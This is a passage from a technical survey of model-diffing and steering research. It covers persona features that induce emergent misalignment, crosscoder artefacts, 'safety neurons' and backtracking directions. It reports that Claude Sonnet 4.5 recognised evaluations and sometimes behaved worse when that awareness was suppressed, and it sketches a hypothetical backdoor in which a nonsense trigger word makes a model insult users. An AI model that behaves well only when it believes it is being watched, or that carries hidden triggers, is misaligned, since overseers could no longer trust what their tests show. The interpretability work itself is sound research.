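The limit on incoherence matters because steering a model hard enough in almost any direction makes it write nonsense. Steering GPT-4o with each of the ten features made it misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several others respond to sarcasm.

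When Wang and colleagues broke misbehaviour down into categories, no single feature had the same profile as any of the fine-tunes. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more factually wrong answers, while one of the sarcasm features did produce wrong answers. A feature can therefore restore a high share of the overall misalignment rate even though it produces a different mixture of bad answers from the fine-tune's.

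A direction found without a dictionary also passed both tests. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared two sets of answers from one misaligned model, as Wang and colleagues describe their method:

d = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

Adding d to an aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating d from many different misaligned fine-tunes made them more aligned, including fine-tunes that weren't used to find it. The direction d is the difference between activations on two kinds of answer within a fine-tune, so finding it didn't require subtracting the base model's activations. The effect of adding d to the aligned model shows that its later layers already respond to d.

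### Rates in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models and reported rates for individual features. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. From the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, they picked between 25 and 39 per model whose descriptions, such as sarcasm, manipulation or refusal, suggested a connection to misalignment.

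Each rate comes from 240 answers, 30 to each of eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table compares the highest rate of misaligned answers from fine-tuning in any of the three fields with the highest rate that one feature produced in an aligned model, again with at most 10% of answers incoherent. The last column treats the aligned models' own rate as zero because it was at most 0.42%.

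| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Highest rate in the aligned model with one feature added | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 62.08% | 1.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 35.00% | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.08% | 24.58% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.67% | 16.25% | 0.61 |

These are the best results from many attempts. Only 25 of the 126 chosen features induced misalignment at all, and the chosen features averaged between 2% and 5% misalignment in the three smaller models. Picking features by their meaning still worked better than drawing them at random from the same group of 200. The random features almost never induced coherent misalignment, averaging 0.2% or less in those models. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it induced misalignment.

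Some features that strongly induced misalignment did not reliably suppress it when subtracted. Three features raised Gemma 2's misalignment above 30%. Subtracting one of them, which is linked to megalomaniac declarations, brought the rate in the misaligned versions close to 1% in all three fields. Subtracting the strongest of the three, which is linked to rigid views about gender, failed to re-align the model across the fields. Qwen's strongest feature failed in the same way. With only the insertion test, these two features would have ranked first in their models.

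Vetter and colleagues also reduced misalignment by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened. In the versions trained on medical advice, strengthening a feature tied to the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. A feature for safety and consent warnings cut Qwen's from 20.74% to 2.50%, and one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's from 27.50% to 1.25%. These changes removed about 93%, 88% and 95% of the misalignment, respectively. The versions trained on security advice were harder to correct, and neither approach made the fine-tuned models more coherent.

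### Suppressing features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into most of these organisms. Anthropic also ran a removal test on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *evaluation awareness* (recognising that a situation is a test), which nobody had trained into it on purpose. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has one section on how the model's internal representations changed during training and another on inhibiting its representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the first section found that features related to evaluations became active more often over the course of post-training.

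Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed such features by steering. The model's output then mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases the model behaved badly more often. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognition of being tested "grew more salient during training" and influences some of the model's behaviour.

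The experiment supports the claim that the trained model uses these features. Suppressing them sometimes increased the bad behaviour, so in those cases the features had been reducing it. Only an insertion test could show whether adding them to an earlier version of the model would make that version recognise tests.

### Why switching on and switching off give different results

Part of the gap may arise because a base model that never misbehaves can get worse by up to 100 percentage points, while a fine-tune that misbehaves 35% of the time can improve by only 35. Kassem and colleagues compare changes in a misalignment score, and in some of their cases the fine-tune's answer was already harmless without steering, so there was no misalignment to reduce. The share scores correct for this, but they also show that adding one feature to Gemma 3 produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning did.

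That excess points to the strength of the push. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues chose strengths that the model could tolerate without becoming incoherent, and these need not match the amount by which fine-tuning changed the feature. Suppose a feature's average strength is 1 in the base model and 4 in the fine-tune. Steering at 20 tests the effect of a change almost seven times as large as the one that fine-tuning made. A closer test would add the change that each token actually underwent:

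h_B → h_B + (f_F − f_B)·d

where f_F and f_B are the feature's strengths in the two models on the same input. If the base model misbehaves at 20 but not at this dose, the feature is capable of producing the behaviour, but its growth during fine-tuning doesn't explain the behaviour by itself.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen several features that lead to the same behaviour, so that if one is removed, the others can still produce it. Kassem and colleagues saw signs of this when they enlarged their dictionary to about 114,000 features. The smaller dictionary had one or two features that controlled the behaviour, while the larger one had about six, each linked to a different kind of harm. Subtracting one of them would presumably leave much of the harm in place.

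Different methods also find different directions for what looks like the same behaviour. In the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the main feature had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with a toxic-persona direction obtained by another method. That is well above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, but removing everything along one direction would still leave a signal along the other with about 98.5% of its length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes a related problem during training, where steering against a trait at a single layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it.

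OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found the opposite asymmetry among the 1,000 features whose activations fell most during fine-tuning. Strengthening some of these re-aligned the misaligned models, but weakening many of the most effective ones did little to make the original model misbehave. They seem to restrain misbehaviour that has some other cause, so weakening them has little effect where that cause is absent. Such a feature would have a high share removed and a low share restored.

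However, strengthening a feature for refusals or safety warnings may suppress bad answers from many causes, including ones unrelated to the feature's weakening during fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues' refusal feature is an extreme case, because strengthening it enough makes the model refuse nearly everything. A low rate of misalignment after strengthening such a feature is therefore weaker evidence about what caused the misalignment than a low rate after subtracting a feature that grew during fine-tuning.

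The successful insertions show that the original models could already behave this way. The features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, because the dictionaries that Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues used predate it. Wang and colleagues also give evidence for why training strengthens the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the wrong advice in all their bad-advice datasets easier for the model to predict, and nearly all the correct advice harder. Strengthening this feature is thus a quick way for the model to fit bad advice, and doing so also brings out the other behaviours that depend on it.

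It is less clear how strong the feature must be to produce the behaviour. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already much stronger than before fine-tuning, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice for 35 steps lowered its score to 0.5%, but the feature weakened without returning to its original level. A removal test that measured only the rate of bad answers would show almost no misalignment in either model, even though the feature was still elevated in both.

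## How much of the gap between two models do the found features account for?

A feature can reliably switch on one behaviour and still account for little of what fine-tuning did, because chat training changes a model in many ways. Minder and colleagues tried to measure the whole change. They added large sets of features from a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B to the base model's activations and measured how close its predictions came to the chat model's. Adding the full dictionary closed 59% of the gap over complete responses and 78% over the first nine tokens, though both figures depend on how the experiment defines the gap.

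### A hybrid whose upper half is the chat model

Minder and colleagues ran each conversation through both versions. At every token they took the base version's activation at layer 13, halfway through the network, and added the contributions of a set S of features, using each feature's chat vector:

h_S = h_B + Σ f_j·d_j(F), summed over the features j in S

The chat version's remaining layers then continued from h_S and predicted the next token. The KL divergence of this prediction from the unmodified chat version's measures the remaining gap. If S is empty, the later layers receive the plain base activation, and the resulting divergence is the full gap. The share restored by S is the fraction by which it reduces this divergence.

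This is only partly a transplant into the base model, because the upper half of the network comes from the chat version. The score therefore can't measure what fine-tuning changed in those layers. The experiment is closer to removing everything fine-tuning changed in the lower half of the chat version and then putting some of it back. The same features might do much less in the complete base model, whose later layers may not respond to them.

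The chat version also helps determine when each feature is active and how strongly, because a crosscoder computes the feature's strength f from both models' activations. The result therefore shows how much of the difference the features can express when their strengths are computed partly from the chat version's activations.

The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and responses written by the chat version. A rerun on 700,000 tokens of real chat logs, whose responses came from other models, gave similar results.

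### Features that only look new

To choose which features to add, Minder and colleagues first ranked them by the lengths of their two output vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues had done:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(F)‖ − ‖d(B)‖) / the longer of the two lengths)

Δ is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 0 if the chat vector is zero. A feature counts as "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. A crosscoder of the original design, with 73,728 features, had 3,176 chat-only features. Many of them made no sense to human readers, so Minder and colleagues looked for a fault in the training.

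They found it in the penalty that keeps most features inactive. For every feature, the original design adds a cost proportional to

f · (‖d(B)‖ + ‖d(F)‖)

This is an L1 penalty, one that grows in proportion to size, and it can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

**Complete Shrinkage.** Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1.5 to the chat version's activation and one of length 0.5 to the base version's, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. Dropping the base vector adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so training shrinks it to zero. Dropping the chat vector would add 2.25 to the error and reduce the penalty by only 1.5, so it survives. The feature then looks as if fine-tuning created it, although the base version has the concept at a third of the strength.

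**Latent Decoupling** splits a concept that both versions represent in the same way into two features, when one shared feature would be enough. If the shared feature has a strength of 3 and two vectors of length 1, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector, have the same total penalty, 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and splitting it produces a false chat-only feature and a false base-only one. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

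To detect both faults, they developed a check called *latent scaling*. For a feature with strength f and chat vector d(F), they find the multiple β of f·d(F) that best fits the base version's activations over many tokens, and do the same for the chat version. The ratio of the two is

ν = β_B / β_F

Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens. Its direction is present in the chat version's activations on all 100 tokens and in the base version's on 80, at the same strength. The base-to-chat ratio is then 0.8, and the feature is mostly shared. A ratio near 0 indicates that the base version has nothing corresponding to the feature.

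Repeating the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on its reconstruction error distinguishes the two causes. If the concept appears in the error, the base vector has shrunk. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features represent it, which is decoupling.

The remedy was *BatchTopK*, which limits active features by keeping only the strongest in each batch, 100 per token on average, instead of penalizing length. Splitting a shared feature into twins now takes up two of those places instead of one, leaving fewer for other features. The table gives the number of features in each design that looked specific to the fine-tune and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

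| Models compared | L1: looked specific | L1: ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: looked specific | BatchTopK: ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune of it | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
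| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no mistakes because it picked out no features. Both rows involve narrower training, where BatchTopK's bias toward shared features hurts most. It favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Kassem and colleagues designed their delta loss partly to counter this bias. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling.

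*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) goes further by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's vectors there at zero. This guarantees room for features specific to one model. But because the design imposes those zeros, they aren't evidence that the other model lacks the concept, so the scaling check is still worth running. Even a feature that passes the check may not be new, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model now uses in different situations.

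### Good rankings and bad ones

The hybrid test can show whether a ranking identifies the features that matter. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They split each group in half by rank and added each half to the base activations separately. If the ranking works, the top half should close more of the gap than the bottom half.

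In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did about as well as those with the lowest, or worse. When the same L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 dictionary therefore contained useful features, but Δ, which is based on vector lengths, did not identify them well. The two complete dictionaries performed almost equally well.

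The 50% figure is impressive because the top half is only 1,588 features, about 2% of the dictionary. The 6% figure is less certain. Only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features meet the chat-only threshold, so the rest have a base vector more than a fifth as long as the chat vector, and the base activation already contains that part. The formula adds the full chat vector, which would count the shared part twice and push the activation too far. If the experiment followed the formula literally, this would hurt the bottom half most and explain some of its poor result. The figures for the full dictionary don't have this problem because they come from replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction.

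Many of the BatchTopK features that count as chat-only are also easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false. Another is active on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but 16 on "When are people scared?". Of several features linked to refusal, one was inactive on a question about building a bomb but strongly active on a remark about disliking French people. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat version with a feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model declined to give instructions but then offered general information about the process.

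The choice of tokens also affects the scores. KL divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens as over whole responses. This is probably because later tokens follow text written by the chat version, which helps even a model without chat training predict what comes next. At the start, the model has little of that text to indicate what kind of response to give. The full dictionary's 78% therefore applies to the part of the response where the two versions' predictions differ most.

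The percentage of KL divergence closed also overstates how much of the distance a patch covers, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two distributions when they are close. A patch that moves an activation halfway to its target would leave about a quarter of the divergence and so close 75% of the gap. Likewise, closing 59% means covering about 36% of the distance, and closing 78% means covering about 53%. The rule is only approximate at the divergences in this experiment, but a score of 59% doesn't mean that the features account for 59% of the difference.

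### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary never rebuilds activations perfectly. The remainder, or *error term*, is the activation minus its reconstruction, and it belongs to no feature. Minder and colleagues tested it by leaving out the dictionary's account of the difference and transplanting only what the dictionary had missed:

features only: h_B + (reconstruction of h_F − reconstruction of h_B)

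error only: h_F − (reconstruction of h_F − reconstruction of h_B)

Over full responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, but over the first nine tokens it performed more than twice as badly as the features. The crosscoder seems to capture how the chat version starts a response much better than how it continues one.

The two shares add up to about 120% because KL divergence isn't additive. Under the square rule, the shares for two unrelated halves of a difference would add up to 100%, while two identical halves would each close 75%, or 150% in total. The 120% total suggests that the features and the error move the prediction partly in the same direction.

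The remainder can matter this much even though the BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87.6% of the variance in the activations, because the difference between the two models is small enough for much of it to fit into the unexplained 12.4%.

A later post by the same researchers, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compares the crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences h_F − h_B. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A version with only 2,304 features closed 82%, compared with the 60% that the post gives for the crosscoder, which had 32 times as many features. Using only features with low scaling ratios, the small version closed 37% at a cut-off that appears to be 0.3 and 55% at a cut-off of 0.6. The crosscoder closed between 10% and 20% with features chosen this way.

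The autoencoder on differences did this even though it explained less variance than one trained on the chat version alone (82% against 91%). The researchers take this as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the autoencoder ignores it. A dictionary's reconstruction quality is therefore a poor substitute for the hybrid test.

### Patching only the markers between turns

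Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are active mainly on these *template tokens*. To measure how much of the difference between the models occurs at these tokens, Minder and colleagues patched whole activations instead of features. The hybrid used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's at all other tokens.

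The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which equals or slightly beats the result of adding the top half of the features. A small number of positions therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap at the start of a response. The experimenters left out the first response token in all conditions because the chat version predicts it directly from a patched position, so its divergence would be almost zero.

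The later layers can use these activations throughout the response, since each new token can attend to the markers. But the patch is much less specific than adding features, because a whole activation at a marker after the user's message may already include the decision whether to refuse it. The result shows where much of the relevant information is stored, but not which features represent it. About half of the early gap remains unexplained and must depend on activations at ordinary words.

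### Moving safety training by the neuron

An older paper, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), transplanted a large set of MLP neurons into models that kept all their own layers. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Unlike dictionary features, neurons are part of the model, so this method has no error term.

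They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in two stages, first on ordinary chat conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses to harmful requests. Both stages only rescaled the neurons' outputs and left the weights alone, which kept each neuron's direction the same in all three versions. For every neuron, they measured how much its activation differed between the chat-trained and the safety-trained version while the model was writing a response:

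change score = √(average over tokens of (activation in one version − activation in the other)²)

The top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, were then patched from the safety-trained model into a less aligned version. To handle long responses, the patch was repeated for every token. At each step, the safety-trained model reads the text so far, its values for the chosen neurons replace those in the less aligned model, and the less aligned model picks the next token.

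A separate model scored the safety of each response, with lower scores meaning safer. The table gives the results on the BeaverTails collection of harmful prompts. The last column shows the share restored, calculated by applying the formula to the published scores.

| Recipient | Before patching | After patching | Safety-trained model | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 0.67 |
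| Llama 2 7B, chat-trained | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 1.02 |
| Mistral 7B, base | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, chat-trained | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 7B, chat-trained | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 0.81 |

Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance in the chat-trained versions. For Gemma, this is true only of the ratio between the two scores (12.6/13.6 = 0.93), and patching closes 81% of the gap between them. On HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs, two harder sets of prompts, it closes between 71% and 82% of the gap for the chat-trained versions.

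The base versions recovered less on BeaverTails, which makes sense because their gap includes everything the chat training did, whereas the choice of neurons reflects only the later safety training. Mistral's base version is an exception on HarmBench, where patching made it safer than the safety-trained model.

Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect, so the choice of neurons matters. But the chosen neurons are by definition the ones that changed the most, and patching a neuron that barely changed does almost nothing. This control therefore doesn't show whether the chosen neurons matter for safety or just changed a lot. Other results suggest that the name "safety neurons" is too narrow. About 15,000 of them also ranked among the top neurons after training for helpfulness, and patching these from the helpful model into the safe one made the safe one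 more helpful and less safe. The words that the top neurons promote had nothing to do with safety, and included food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets.

As in the hybrid test, the fine-tuned model has to run alongside the recipient, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They add that the results might differ when training changes all the weights, as most real fine-tuning does.

Later estimates of how many neurons matter vary with the definition. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps the figure of about 5%. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 1% of neurons are safety neurons. Its criterion is stricter because, as *SafeSeek* (2026) summarises it, a neuron has to be active on harmful requests and dormant on harmless ones.

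Some sets are also more stable across random seeds than others. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five seeds and found over 95% overlap between the sets. *NeST* (2026), which picks neurons by training a classifier on activations, reports an average overlap of 76.8% between seeds and attributes the variation mainly to neurons near the cut-off.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, tests neurons one by one. It replaces each candidate's activation on harmful requests with the neuron's average on safe ones and measures how far the probability of a refusal falls. A candidate passes only if its effect stands out against those of 300 control neurons from outside the candidate group. The study then repeats the procedure to find backup neurons. This is a removal test within a single model, so it can't show how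 much the neurons would close a gap between two models. But it tests each neuron's own contribution, whereas a set of 20,000 can pass as a whole even if many of its members do nothing.

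## Why can a real difference do nothing in the base model?

Some directions strongly affect a fine-tuned model but have no visible effect when added to its base model. The clearest example involves *backtracking*, in which a model abandons its current approach to a problem and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Backtracking is typical of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences per response (27.6 against 14.4) and backtracked in a larger share of them.

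### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the cause of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama-3.1-8B, the base model here, to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same responses through both models and computed one vector from each:

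v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation at comparable positions in all responses

The activations came from layer 10 of 32, in a window from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, which usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. A vector taken from the word "Wait" might only represent that word, while an earlier window is more likely to capture whatever leads up to it. Vectors from the earlier window also worked better in practice.

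The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues added each to both models and counted how many of the generated words were "wait" or "hmm". Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more by similar amounts, even though one came from a model that doesn't backtrack. Neither vector ever made the base model backtrack.

In the terms of the small flattery model, the base model already had the signal but not the reader. Fine-tuning changed how later layers use this direction. A search for new features would therefore probably miss it, because a crosscoder would give it similar output vectors for both models and so count it as shared.

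To check whether the vector directly makes the word "wait" more likely, Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns activations into word scores. The base model's layer-10 vector did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. This fits the layer-10 vector's failure to cause backtracking in the base model. A vector that raised the score of "wait" directly would probably do so in both models, because their output matrices are closely related, but the effect of a vector that works through later layers depends on what those layers do with it.

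The result has some weak points, since the direction was present on most tokens, did not reliably indicate when the reasoning model was about to backtrack, and worked only at moderate strengths. Ward and colleagues therefore suspect that it is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. In a forum post about the study, they say they could not establish what concept it represents. They considered whether it represents uncertainty, but the evidence was inconclusive.

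Ward and colleagues' measure of backtracking is also rough. Without steering, GPT-4o had also classified about 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking, and this fell to 48% at the higher steering strengths. When Ward and colleagues read flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. The count could miss a base model that revised its approach without using either of the words it counts. They also chose the layer and window by their effect on the reasoning model, so the best place to steer the base model could be somewhere else.

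Laubrock found a similar gap between having information and using it. He asked models whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". A simple classifier could predict the right answer almost perfectly from any model's activations, but several base models did not use that information when they answered. Post-training corrected their answers. Adding a truth signal to one of those base models would probably have little effect, because the signal is already there.

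Refusal is different, since base models already refuse some harmful requests. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that a refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model also works in its base model, so the base model must have components that respond to it. A refusal direction from the base model had only a limited effect in the instruction-tuned model, because post-training had changed the direction.

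### Crossing early and late layers

Ward and colleagues tested one direction. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) asks the same question about a whole network, testing whether the late layers of a fine-tuned model still have their effect when they receive the output of the base model's early layers. The test has four steps.

1. Give both models the same prompt and let each pick its likeliest next token. While they agree, add the token and continue. Stop at the first disagreement.
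2. Cut both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way through (layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B).
3. Run all four combinations of early layers and late layers. In each, the late layers recompute their own keys and values from the activations they receive.
4. For each combination, record Y, the logit of the token that the fine-tune preferred minus the logit of the token that the base model preferred.

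Swapping the base model's late layers for the fine-tune's has one effect on the base model's early state and another on the fine-tune's:

Δ_B = Y(base early, fine-tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ_F = Y(fine-tuned early, fine-tuned late) − Y(fine-tuned early, base late)

C = Δ_F − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the new late layers work equally well on either state. If it is positive, they work better on the state that the fine-tune's own early layers produce. Here is an example with invented numbers:

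| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Fine-tuned early layers | −1.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 |

C is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The columns of the same table give insertion and removal tests of the early state. Inserting the fine-tune's early state into the base model raises Y by 2.0, from −3.0 to −1.0. Replacing it in the fine-tune with the base model's early state lowers Y by 3.6, from 1.4 to −2.2. The removal effect is larger than the insertion effect by 1.6, which equals C because C is the interaction between removal and insertion when the whole early state is the candidate difference. C is the same whether the late layers are taken to need the early ones or the reverse.

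Zhou's measurements vary widely between fine-tunes. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that NVIDIA trained on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits to Y when they received the base model's early state and 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. C was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the late layers had a large effect even when the early state came from a model without the mathematics training.

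Five instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, gave the opposite result. Their late layers added 0.76 logits on average when run on the base model's early state and 2.44 when run on their own model's, so C was 1.68. C was positive for all five, from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral. The late layers made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on the base model's state and in 51% on their own model's. Transplanting only the late layers would therefore lose more than two-thirds of their effect on the logits.

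The size of the training effect doesn't determine C. Zhou compared seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, and C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the finished Tulu model, an assistant whose developers published its intermediate stages. C was +0.46 after Tulu's first stage, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and +1.73 after preference training. C was close to zero for two more models that Zhou trained further on code and on biomedical text, although both had measurably learned their subjects.

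Ward and colleagues' reasoning model was among the seven, with a C of +1.39. Its late layers work better with its own early state, which is consistent with their result. But this value covers first disagreements of every kind, and few of them can involve backtracking.

A positive C could also arise if fine-tuning had rotated the activation space, so that the two halves of a hybrid no longer fitted together. Zhou tested this by fitting a rotation between the models on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. It also stayed positive for all five instruction-tuned models at every cut Zhou tried, from 40% of the depth to the last layer. However, the test measures only a choice between two tokens at one position, and Zhou did not let the hybrids write complete answers.

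### The same answers, requested in two ways

Published fine-tunes differ in their data, training method and length of training, so comparing them can't show what makes C large. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed only in how the prompt requested an answer format. One model's prompts used ordinary language, and the other's used an invented code for each format, such as "DAX". Both models learned to answer the same short problems in four formats: plain text, the data formats JSON and XML, and the answer spelled backwards. The correct responses and training settings were also the same.

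Zhou repeated this with three random seeds on each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,928 training examples per run. All twelve models learned the task, producing the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Zhou then measured C at the first token of the response on 468 held-out prompts.

| Base model | Training seed | C with familiar instructions | C with invented codes | Shift |
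|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Using codes raised C in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, because Y depends on which competing token the experimenter subtracts. Zhou had to change that choice after finding that the two models in a pair were almost never compared against the same token. Using only the correct token's logit gives a shift of 4.13 for Llama but only 2.15 for Qwen, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

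Even with the codes, C stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs. This means that the fine-tuned late layers had more effect when given the base model's early state than when given the fine-tuned model's.

Zhou suggests that the difference comes from routing. An instruction to answer in JSON puts the base model into a state that represents JSON, which the fine-tuned late layers can use. "DAX" has no meaning in the base model, so fine-tuning must teach the early layers to connect it with a format, and the late layers come to depend on the result. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not identify the components involved.

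This matters for any behaviour that fine-tuning has tied to an unfamiliar cue. Suppose a model has learned to insult the user whenever a nonsense word appears in the prompt. The part that produces the insult may sit in the late layers, where a removal test would find it. Adding only that part to the base model could fail, because the base model's early layers don't turn the nonsense word into anything the late part can use. The experimenter would have to transplant the recognition of the word as well. Swapping the prompt's stored keys and values may fail to transfer some behaviours for a related reason. But Zhou's experiment covers two small models and four harmless formats, so it is unknown how strongly this applies to planted behaviours.

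### Vectors that carry over to a related model

Other vectors move between related models fairly well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) froze all of a model's weights and trained one steering vector per layer, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to make correct answers more likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% reached by training all the weights.

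They then added the vectors trained in one model to a related model of the same size. They scored the transfer in the same way as the share restored, dividing the gain from the borrowed vectors by the gain from the recipient's own. A score of 1 means the borrowed vectors worked as well as the recipient's own.

| Family | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base |
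|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

All the shares are positive, so the vectors work at least partly in a model that was not used to train them. In each family, they worked better going from the base model to the instruction-tuned one than the other way. The difference was larger for backtracking, where directions from the base model worked in the fine-tune but those from the fine-tune had no effect in the base model. Instruction tuning seems to preserve most of what the base model's layers respond to and add new responses.

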